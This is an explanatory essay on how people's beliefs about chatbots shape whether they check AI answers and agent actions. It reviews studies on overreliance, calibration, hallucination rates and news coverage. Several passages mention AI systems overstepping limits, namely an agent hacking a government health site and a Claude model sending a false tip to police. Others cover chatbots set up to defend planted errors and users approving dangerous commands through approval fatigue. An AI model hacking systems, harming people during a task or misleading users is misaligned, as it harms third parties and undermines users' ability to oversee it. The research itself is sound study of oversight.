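Suppose a woman organising a memorial event asks a chatbot, without web search, where a little-known quotation comes from. She plans to print the answer in the programme. Looking it up would take her five minutes and would reveal a mistake nine times out of ten. If she prints the wrong source, she will spend two hours correcting and reprinting the programme. Checking saves her time on average if

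p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss from using a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. With d = 0.9, L = 120 minutes and c = 5 minutes, checking pays when p is above 5 / (0.9 × 120), or about 4.6%. If p is 10%, the five-minute check saves her 10.8 minutes on average. If p is 2%, it saves only about two.

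Her account of chatbots affects her estimate of p. The table shows the p she might estimate for the quotation and for a second question about why a formula in a spreadsheet she has just made gives the wrong total. Both questions are assumed to have the same d, L and c. The percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured what people who hold each account would estimate.

| Her account | Source of the quotation | Fault in her spreadsheet |
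|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 1%, so she doesn't check | 50%, so she checks |
| Autocomplete | 40%, so she checks | 40%, so she checks |
| World-model | 10%, so she checks | 3%, so she doesn't check |
| Filtered-sampling | 30%, so she checks | 10%, so she checks |

If she believes the chatbot looks up its answers in a database, she trusts the quotation, even though no database contains her new spreadsheet. If the chatbot gets 30% of such quotations wrong, she loses 36 minutes on average by not checking. With a check, she would spend an average of 8.6 minutes, including five on the check itself and 3.6 on the errors it misses.

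People who accept the same account can still make quite different estimates, though. Someone who accepts the filtered-sampling account but thinks the filters have removed the mistakes might put both figures at 2% and check nothing. Someone who accepts the world-model account might assume that the model has learned the quotation.

A better account doesn't necessarily lead to more checking either. If the woman switched from the lookup account to the world-model account, she would start checking the quotation and stop checking the spreadsheet, so she would check just as often as before. Experiments therefore need to measure which errors people catch as well as how often they check.

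The other terms in the rule can matter more than p. If the quotation is for a message to a friend and a mistake would waste only five minutes of her time, a five-minute check is never worthwhile. If she asks the same chatbot whether it is sure, c falls to a few seconds, but d may be close to zero. She can also leave the quotation out, an option the rule doesn't include.

### A cover letter with planted errors

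Rismani and colleagues tested whether understanding an AI writing assistant helps people catch its errors. They recruited 48 people who said they knew little about such assistants and randomly assigned 24 to each of two videos. The four-minute functional video explained how to use the assistant. The structural video, which lasted about nine minutes, also explained that a language model generates likely continuations of the user's text and that the program filters these before showing them. This explanation combined parts of the autocomplete and filtered-sampling accounts.

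Participants then had 15 minutes, or 20 if they asked for more time, to write a cover letter of about 300 words for a customer-service job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They could also type instructions such as "use positive language" into a separate box. The researchers had set the assistant to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. They expected the structural group to accept fewer of these mistakes and to write letters with fewer errors.

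Instead, Grammarly, a program that checks grammar and spelling, found more errors per word in the structural group's letters. The groups' averages differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67, unrelated to the d in the checking rule). If error rates in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter from the structural group would have a higher error rate than one from the other group about 68% of the time.

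The structural group also accepted more of the planted mistakes. In the table below, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the videos had no effect.

| | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that the program filters suggestions | 21% | 79% | < .001 |
| Knew that suggestions are likely continuations | 75% | 92% | .125 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | .015 |
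| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | .253 |
| Share of the letter that participants wrote themselves | 61% | 58% | .305 |

Someone who chose suggestions at random would have picked a faulty one 40% of the time, so both groups avoided many of the mistakes. The two groups also asked for suggestions, edited them and typed instructions about equally often. The researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant differences between the groups.

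In interviews, participants said they chose suggestions that sounded like them or fitted the sentence they were writing. These reasons are sensible but have little to do with how a language model works.

### How strong is the evidence that the longer video did harm?

Native language could explain part of the result, because 16 of the 24 people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with only 10 of the 24 in the structural group. Participants wrote around 60% of their letters themselves, so Grammarly's count includes their own mistakes as well as the assistant's. When Rismani and colleagues accounted for native language in their analysis of the faulty suggestions, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant (p = .073 per word and .132 for the share). They do not report the same analysis for the errors in the finished letters, where native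 language could matter most.

The researchers also used a one-sided test for those errors, which can detect a difference in only one direction, even though the result went against their prediction. This doesn't matter much, because a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .025. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and they did not correct it for the number of comparisons.

The pilot study is another reason for caution. It had eight participants, and 22% of the suggestions accepted in the functional group were faulty, compared with 11% in the structural group. The main study found nearly the reverse, but its estimate is also very uncertain. With 24 people in each of the two groups, an effect size of 0.67 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.1, which would hardly be noticeable, to about 1.2, which would be very large.

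The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a short lesson like this does not make people much better at catching such errors, but much weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

The result also concerns spelling mistakes, which language models rarely make by themselves. The researchers had to tell the assistant, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, to make them. A reader can spot a misspelling without knowing anything about language models. Knowing how these models work should help more with errors that look right, such as invented citations, but the experiment included none. A person who understands language models well might even check spelling less carefully, since they would not expect mistakes.

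The experiment also did not isolate the effect of learning the autocomplete account, because three-quarters of the functional group already knew or guessed that suggestions were likely continuations. The longer video mainly taught people about the filter and how the assistant used their instructions.

### Did people think the filter had caught the errors?

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much. The structural group did find it easier to use, rating it 4.4 out of 5 on average against 3.9, but this difference was no longer significant after a correction for comparing five aspects of the experience. One participant in the group called the assistant "very functional" and felt able to dismiss bad suggestions.

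A more specific explanation is that some people who had heard about the filter thought it had already removed most of the errors. This would be the misreading of the filtered-sampling account described earlier, and it fits the large difference in how many people knew about the filter, but the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought it removed. Participants can't have thought it removed every error, because everyone in the study noticed errors in the suggestions. When the researchers asked whether the suggestions were error-free, the average answer on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.1 in the structural group and 1.7 in the functional group, which was not a significant difference.

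The filter removed only duplicates and blocked content, and the assistant added the planted mistakes afterward. A participant could therefore answer the question about the filter correctly and still be wrong about what the filter did. The researchers' list of topics for the structural video does not include the assistant's errors or limits.

The result may also have more mundane explanations. The structural group had watched a video more than twice as long, so they may have been more tired. Rismani and colleagues also mention that this group may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their spelling. A few members did write more detailed instructions, for example asking the assistant to "weave" particular jobs into the letter. None of these explanations has been tested.

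### Music recommenders and cruise control

Rismani and colleagues had expected understanding to help, partly because of earlier research on simpler systems. In a 2012 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio service that chose songs for them. Listeners could adjust it by rating songs or by telling it, for example, to prefer garage rock. Everyone got a 15-minute introduction, and about half also spent 15 minutes learning how the service chose songs, including how it determined that two artists were similar. Both groups then used the service at home for five days.

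People who received the extra lesson did better on questions about how to steer the service, both straight afterwards and five days later. Of the 30 people in this group, 22 also became more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 others.

The evidence that this knowledge made the service work better for them is weaker. Neither the extra lesson nor how well people understood the service by the end predicted whether they were satisfied with the music or thought their adjustments had been worth the effort. People whose understanding improved more during the five days were more likely to say the effort had been worthwhile, but that improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. Learning may have helped them adjust the service, or a rewarding experience may have helped them learn.

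Choosing music also differs from checking facts because a song is right if the listener likes it, so there is no hidden error to find. Confidence helps if it encourages a listener to try more settings, but it could do harm if it persuades a chatbot user that they no longer need to look things up.

A smaller study by Kulesza and colleagues in 2013 compared different explanations of a music recommender. Among the 17 participants, those who got the fullest and most accurate explanation achieved three of the four best scores for understanding the recommender. Very simplified explanations took more mental effort and reduced people's trust. Slogans such as "it's just autocomplete" might have the same problem, but the study measured people's understanding of the recommender, not whether they caught its mistakes.

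Research on drivers addresses checking more directly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020), which summarises the cruise-control experiment described earlier, reports that drivers who scored higher on a knowledge test switched the system off faster when it missed a hazard. *Advanced vehicle technology*, another report on 78 drivers in a simulator, found that those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive. Looking at the road is a direct measure of monitoring, so this is some of the best evidence that understanding and checking go together.

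However, the better-informed drivers were also more likely to step in when they didn't need to. They switched off the cruise control more often than the others for a slow motorcycle that it had missed, but also for a slow vehicle that it had detected and was already braking for. They were no more likely to switch it off for roadworks or for a car at the edge of the lane. Stepping in unnecessarily does a driver little harm, but a chatbot user who rejected correct answers in the same way would be underrelying on the chatbot.

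The informed drivers had also learned where their system might fail, which is more specific than learning that a writing assistant filters its suggestions. Knowing where to look for failures could explain why the driving results were more encouraging, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Suspecting an error and accepting it anyway

People who notice a problem do not always deal with it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people scrolled, typed, copied and pasted while working with a chatbot. The tasks were to rank 15 objects by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, to summarise a scientific article, and to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, changed 11 facts from the article, and offered 20 false details about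 the trip, such as incorrect ticket prices. It defended these errors when challenged.

Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by how many of the errors ended up in people's summaries and travel plans. For the survival task, they compared the quality of each person's rankings with and without the chatbot. They used software to group similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and found five patterns that were associated with high or low overreliance.

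While planning the trip, people who overrelied on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. They were also more likely to begin by reading the task. In the survival task, careful users tended to read the chatbot's answer and then rank the objects themselves, while others went back to the chatbot for each object. When summarising the article, careful users changed individual words and phrases, while the others mostly moved large blocks of text.

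The link between frequent pasting and overreliance is partly true by definition, because a person who pastes a paragraph without editing it keeps any errors it contains. The 15-minute limit per task may also have pushed people to work quickly. The patterns could still help software recognise when a user might need a reminder to check, but they do not explain why that user isn't checking.

In the fifth pattern, nine people who overrelied on the chatbot in the survival task paused for a long time and then typed questions to it. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" They suspected that something was wrong, but they asked the chatbot about it and accepted its answer. One participant said they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me".

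In terms of the checking rule, these people had raised their estimate of p, but the check they chose had a d close to zero because the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors. A chatbot without that instruction might have admitted the mistake. But chatbots also sometimes abandon correct answers when a user objects, so a chatbot's response to a challenge is not good evidence of whether its original answer was right.

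Knowing how a chatbot works could plausibly help here. Someone who knows that the same model writes both the answer and its defence has a reason to check the answer against another source. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they did not measure participants' beliefs about how chatbots work.

### Checking health advice

Much of the evidence about checking outside the laboratory is self-reported. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 people, recruited through Prolific, about where they had looked for health information in the previous year. Almost all had used a search engine, and 63 had used a chatbot. The table shows how many said they had cross-checked the information from each source and how many said they had followed it.

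| | Cross-checked | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines (291 users) | 144 (49%) | 184 (63%) |
| Health websites (203 users) | 63 (31%) | 132 (65%) |
| Chatbots (63 users) | 12 (19%) | 30 (48%) |

Among the chatbot users, 30 people followed the advice and only 12 cross-checked, so at least 18 people, or 29% of chatbot users, followed it without cross-checking. The same calculation for search engines gives at least 40 people, or 14% of users. Judging by these counts alone, chatbot users seem more careless than search engine users.

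The low rate of cross-checking is less alarming than it seems, because more than half of the chatbot users did not follow the advice, and people have little reason to check advice they have decided to ignore. Chatbot users were also less likely to have asked about a health condition or symptoms (54%, compared with 85% of search-engine users), so a mistake may often have mattered less.

Some may also have consulted another source before asking the chatbot. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of 2,002 American adults, about a third of whom had used language models for health questions. Of that third, 62% still typically went to a search engine first. A person who has already read several websites may not think of them as a check on the chatbot.

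The sample is also small. If 12 of 63 people cross-check, the true rate among similar users could be from about 11% to 30%. Chatbots and people's habits may have changed since 2024.

The quality of the checks also matters. Participants described 16 ways they had checked a chatbot's health information. Twelve involved a Google search or a reputable health website, and none involved talking to a doctor or another health professional. When the information came from a search engine, asking a health professional was the most common check, at 40 of 132.

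The survey provides little evidence that knowing chatbots better makes people check more. Familiarity with ChatGPT was almost uncorrelated with cross-checking (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1), and people with a more favourable attitude to AI cross-checked slightly less (−0.13). Both figures combine all the sources a person used, so they are weak evidence about chatbots in particular. Familiarity is also a poor measure of understanding, as the Searchlight survey showed.

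## What do users learn from using a chatbot?

Most people learn about chatbots by using them. Someone who sees a chatbot solve a hard physics problem will probably expect it to solve an easy one, without having any theory of how it does either. They form a mental model of what the chatbot can do, but that model can be wrong even if everything they saw was accurate.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

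*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this kind of guessing the human generalization function. The function, b(x | x′, f), is a person's belief, after seeing how model f answered question x′, that it will answer question x correctly.

Wrong guesses about what a model can do can make a better model less useful. In one example, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who has tried both might use A only for arithmetic and B for all three subjects. If she asks B about each subject equally often, it will be wrong a third of the time while A is always right, even though B can answer every question that A can.

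To measure how people generalise, the researchers asked participants on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to a different question and asked again. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 sets of test questions, on subjects including law and logic. Most random pairs of questions did not change people's minds, so the researchers looked for pairs that would, and trained a small language model to predict these changes. It predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, people doubted a model's ability in chemistry after it got a basic question about colour wrong, but changed their view little if it got the question right.

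Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For users who would rely on a model if it seemed at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who required 99%, it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392. They concluded that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become overconfident in them.

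The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, the score mostly measures how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. It implies that they gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The difference between the two is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The results still show that GPT-4's advantage disappeared when mistakes were heavily penalized. The models are also very old now, and nobody in the study used one for a task.

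Llama-2 correctly tracked which football player was in which position, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. It also worked out an economic quantity but got a sum wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, and keep expecting this after seeing evidence against it. The assumption works fairly well when judging people, since anyone who can do economics can usually add.

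*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that an AI system's past behaviour, however closely observed, only narrows down what it will do in a new setting, because different internal world models can produce the same behaviour up to that point. For example, the taxi network trained on shortest routes produced nearly perfect routes until the researchers forced it to make detours.

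### Judging an answer by its explanation

People also judge an answer by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared 301 people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

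A reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is well calibrated if 80% of the answers are right, but her ratings don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The ability to separate them is called discrimination. The study measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's confidence scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that their explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

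In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People responded sensibly to these phrases, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this task with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the phrase about certainty. This suggests that regular users would be wrong to treat a detailed answer as a careful one, though they could easily learn to do so.

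When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, since doubting an answer helps little without a better one to replace it. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

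The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People's overconfidence might be smaller with everyday questions. A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether its answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews later work and finds discrimination scores, which measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding more than half of the correct ones.

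### Mistakes on easy and hard tasks

If people expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do, a mistake on an easy task should put them off more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), using a tool that turns written instructions into diagrams. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others.

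Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price and got their attempt, so the best strategy was to bid what they thought the attempt was worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

These bids fell by less than a quarter. Ignoring effort and dislike of risk, they should have fallen by almost half, because a 90% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 45 cents and a 50% chance is worth 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions, so their bids also reflected how well they thought they could do that. But if this had lowered every bid by the same proportion, the bids would still have fallen by almost half. Participants seem to have relied heavily on what they already thought about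 AI.

The average bid was 23 cents after the tool failed on easy tasks and 25 cents after it failed on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = .16). This was unexpected, partly because a 2025 study by Raux and Dreyfuss had found that people think an AI is less accurate after it fails on an easy task.

The two results may be compatible. In the diagram experiment, failures on easy tasks did lower people's ratings of how useful AI is in general. Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five failures on easy tasks than after five on hard ones, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. People who follow AI may already know that it can fail at easy tasks.

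Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept strange failures if the failures follow a clear pattern. For example, people know what a calculator can do, even though it is nothing like a person. Their experiment made the pattern easy to see by showing the diagrams in order of difficulty, but a chatbot's mistakes don't come in any such order.

### Which warning signs people learn

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied what people learn to look for when checking machine translations. They gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. A separate program used the translation to answer a question about each passage. For each sentence, participants could accept the machine translation or give up points for a professional one. They also lost points if they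 missed a mistranslation that led to a wrong answer, so the best strategy was to replace only those mistranslations.

People with intermediate or fluent French got better at this with practice, but those with only basic French did not, and increasingly paid for translations they didn't need. The easiest warning signs to learn were incomplete or unnatural English and evidence that the system had misheard a sound. Participants seemed to know from the start that names and rare words were risky. Subject matter was the hardest sign to learn. The system made more mistakes on sport than on science, but hardly anyone learned to use this.

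The researchers also gave some participants either a transcript of the speech or highlighting on the parts of the translation that another program had flagged as wrong.

| | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts helped people understand the system, while highlighting encouraged overreliance. People often replaced whatever was highlighted, so they got more correct answers but lost points. The better kind of help depends on the price of a professional translation. In a hospital, the extra correct answers might easily justify the expense. Each group had only 15 people, and fluent French speakers did worse with a transcript than without one, perhaps because they listened less carefully.

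Chatbot users have a harder task than people playing the game. Awkward wording was one of the easiest signs to learn, but a chatbot's mistakes are usually as fluent as the rest of its text. They are more like the errors about sport, which were common in that subject but had no obvious warning signs. The game also penalised people for missing an important error, whereas a chatbot user who accepts a false date may never find out.

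### Why experience goes out of date

People form habits with chatbots quickly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users and found that they settled early into ways of writing to a chatbot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found much the same among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Overall behaviour changed over time, but mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Both studies looked at what people typed, so they do not show whether people learned when to trust the answers. But they fit the survey finding that regular users know no more than others about how chatbots answer.

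Chatbots change while users are learning about them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a model's "hallucination rate", which is how often it guesses when it does not know a fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports late-2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

These figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of its answers wrong. The rate is

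wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

so it leaves out every question the model got right. The table shows two invented models answering 100 questions each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong | 9 | 8 |
| Not attempted | 1 | 72 |
| Guessing rate | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 9% | 8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 9% | 29% |

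Model A guesses far more often, but someone who reads only the answers the two models give will find more mistakes in model B's. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose questions that were hard for the best models of the time, and models had to answer without tools such as web search. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate and its net score of 54 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong.

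The guessing rate measures how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge, and this can change quickly. In late 2025, the technology site The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis later removed some questions that had become too easy, but that can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 11%. Someone who learned from Gemini 3 Pro that a confident answer about an obscure fact could well be a guess would now be too suspicious of Gemini 4 Carbon. A user who got used to Gemini 4 Carbon replying that it didn't know, and then switched to GPT-6.2 Astra, would trust the new model too much. Users might not notice a change of model, because the chat window can look the same.

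A bad experience can also put people off a tool for too long. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided a forecasting program after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People who stop using a tool get no further evidence about it, so they may not find out that it has improved.

### Personal questions

When someone asks a chatbot a personal question, there may be no mistake to notice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use chatbots as "oracles", asking for a verdict on a subjective personal matter. Asking whether a text message means that a friend is upset counts as oracle use, but asking for several ways to read the message does not. Asking the chatbot to make a decision, judge someone's behaviour or write a personal message also counts.

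Researchers collected 140,834 messages that 52 people had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026, and sorted them with a language model. The share of oracle requests rose over that period. Before seeing the results, participants ranked eight ways they might have used the chatbot. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. Asking the chatbot to decide for them was the most common use in the messages, but it ranked fourth in participants' own reports. After seeing the results, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

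The study is good evidence that people misjudge their own habits, but not that those habits harm them, because it recorded what people asked and not whether they followed the answers. Oracle use is also a broad category, which includes asking a chatbot to write a text cancelling a meeting. Some of the mismatch may come from how the language model sorted the requests, since its labels matched those of human experts only about 70% of the time.

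In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss a personal decision with either an AI or what they believed was another person. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed person. The supposed person was also an AI, so differences in how the two wrote may explain some of the gap.

The researchers also analysed messages from 1,015 people who had used one of three chatbots for three weeks. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the chatbot that affirmed its users, 5.5% to the one that challenged them and 4.4% to the more balanced one. The differences are small, but the study assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the results suggest that a chatbot's style can change what people ask it to do.

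### From checking answers to checking actions

An agent may ask for permission before it acts, but the request can be a line of code that is much harder to judge than a paragraph. Some mistakes are also hard to undo, such as the false tip that a Claude model sent to a police website in 2026.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's requests to take an action. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of requests were harmless, so we can't conclude from this figure alone that users are careless.

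Anthropic had a research firm test 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the firm replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share who rejected it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

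Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Still, the low rejection rate late in a session suggests that approving harmless requests teaches people to approve the next request.

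The checking rule from the previous section shows why this is a problem. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would lose the user ten hours of work. A careful check that catches 90% of dangerous commands saves about 32 seconds per command on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes 20 seconds. A glance that catches 5% saves less than two seconds. A tired user who glances at every command may therefore spend more time on approvals than the glances save.

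Reading a command carefully may not be enough to judge whether it is safe. Anthropic gives the example of sending code to an online repository, which can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. The command may look normal in both cases, so the user has to know where the code is going and who can see it, which is a different skill from spotting a doubtful sentence in a chatbot's answer.

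People are more critical of plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, perhaps because they can compare a plan with what they wanted, though some may simply have changed their minds. The agent may still carry out a good plan badly, and asking it how it is getting on may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident about whether they would succeed, and that several of the leading ones became more overconfident as they worked through a long task.

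## How do journalists describe language models, and does it matter?

About half of American adults still did not use chatbots in early 2026, so much of what they believe about chatbots must come from other people, including journalists. Regular users also depend on the news to learn what they can't see in a chat window, such as what an agent did during a company's tests. A reporter has to choose a verb for what the system did and decide whose action it was, often in a headline of a dozen words.

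### Human-like verbs

In *AnthroScore* (2024), Cheng, Gligoric and colleagues measured how human a text makes a technology sound. Their program hides the technology's name in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = log( P("he" or "she") / P("it") )

If the human pronouns get a probability of 0.2 and "it" gets 0.6, the score is about −1.1. Swapping the probabilities makes it about +1.1. The researchers scored 15 years of research papers, along with news articles about some of them. The papers' scores rose over time and were highest for work on language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they covered. Journalists therefore seem to have added to a habit that researchers already had.

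Journalists use verbs for mental states when describing AI less often than one might expect. In *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news for such verbs. "Needs" most often followed "AI", with 661 cases, and "knows" most often followed "ChatGPT", with only 32. Many uses of "needs" are harmless, because AI needs data in the same sense that a car needs petrol.

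The two findings are compatible because a phrase can suggest a person without using a mental verb. "Submitted a tip" contains no mental verb, but if its subject were hidden, most readers would guess a person. Neither method shows whether a phrase is misleading or just convenient.

Since 2023 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, has advised journalists not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems or call them "he" or "she". The advice is harder to apply to actions than to feelings, because if an agent sends an email, "sent" is both the simplest verb and an accurate one. The AP's advice may be one reason why mental verbs are rare, but the counts don't separate newsrooms that follow it from those that don't.

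### Databases, next words and parrots

Short descriptions of language models in the press often mix several accounts. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding*, a 2023 memo about AI in search engines, calls them "systems that use massive databases of existing information to predict and create content". "Predict" belongs to the autocomplete account, while "massive databases" suggests the lookup account. The memo doesn't explain that the text is used to train the models, not to look up answers. A reader could easily end up believing the lookup account, which was the most popular answer in the Searchlight survey two years later. However, nobody has shown that descriptions like this one made it popular.

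The same memo quotes Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, who calls AI "a word prediction algorithm" and says it can't reason about the world. Anyone who read the whole memo therefore saw both accounts, with nothing to help them choose between the two.

A 2024 AP story published by ABC News, *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*, is more careful. It says that AI models' ability to "predict the most plausible next word in a sentence" lets them give sophisticated answers but also makes them prone to errors. This is a good explanation for its length because it links the successes and the failures to one process. But it leaves out post-training, so a reader would not learn that developers can make errors more or less common by changing what they reward.

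Some writers still defend the parrot image. In February 2026 Salvaggio wrote that "the frame holds" and called systems made of several agents a "stochastic flock". He accepts that these systems can write code and rewrite it until it works. To explain why agents have become more reliable, he notes that developers now have systems produce many more outputs and then average them or have other agents verify them. So although he defends the parrot image, his explanation is close to the filtered-sampling account.

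Scott Alexander argued against the image in the same month, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He and Salvaggio disagree less directly than their titles suggest, because Alexander's argument is about how a network computes, while Salvaggio's is mainly about accountability.

The world-model account is less common in news stories, where journalists often use an ordinary human verb instead. When an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health site, The Times of London wrote that "the agent was conducting its own research". A reader can't tell whether the reporter meant that the system kept track of what it was looking for, which is a claim about how it works, or was just using a convenient phrase.

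Norman Lewis quotes that line disapprovingly in *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the British online magazine spiked. He also quotes the Financial Times, which described agents as bots that "perform complex tasks independently based on human instructions". Lewis thinks this is a contradiction, and that human agency or stupidity caused what happened. But a building contractor also works independently on a client's instructions, and may knock down a wall the client wanted to keep. The people who gave the agent its access can be responsible for the hack even if none of them chose that step.

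Lewis draws on a critique by Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who want writers to describe what the software computes and to name the people who build and use it. Naming these people is useful whenever it adds a fact to the story, but less useful if it replaces the description of what the system did.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Early news coverage used "hallucination" loosely. A Morning Consult memo applied the term to an AI system that "responds in unpredictable ways or with convincing but completely made-up information", and its examples included Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling users that it wanted to be "alive". The meaning has since narrowed. Anthropic's transparency page, under the heading "Making up facts", explains "hallucinate" as stating false information as if it were true.

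Lewis objects in *spiked* that the word "hallucination" makes a computer's error sound like a human disorder, and he prefers "unsupported output". Salvaggio qualifies the word by writing "so-called hallucinations". *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, objects for a different reason. A person who hallucinates perceives something wrongly but may still be trying to tell the truth. The paper argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, and so its output fits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit.

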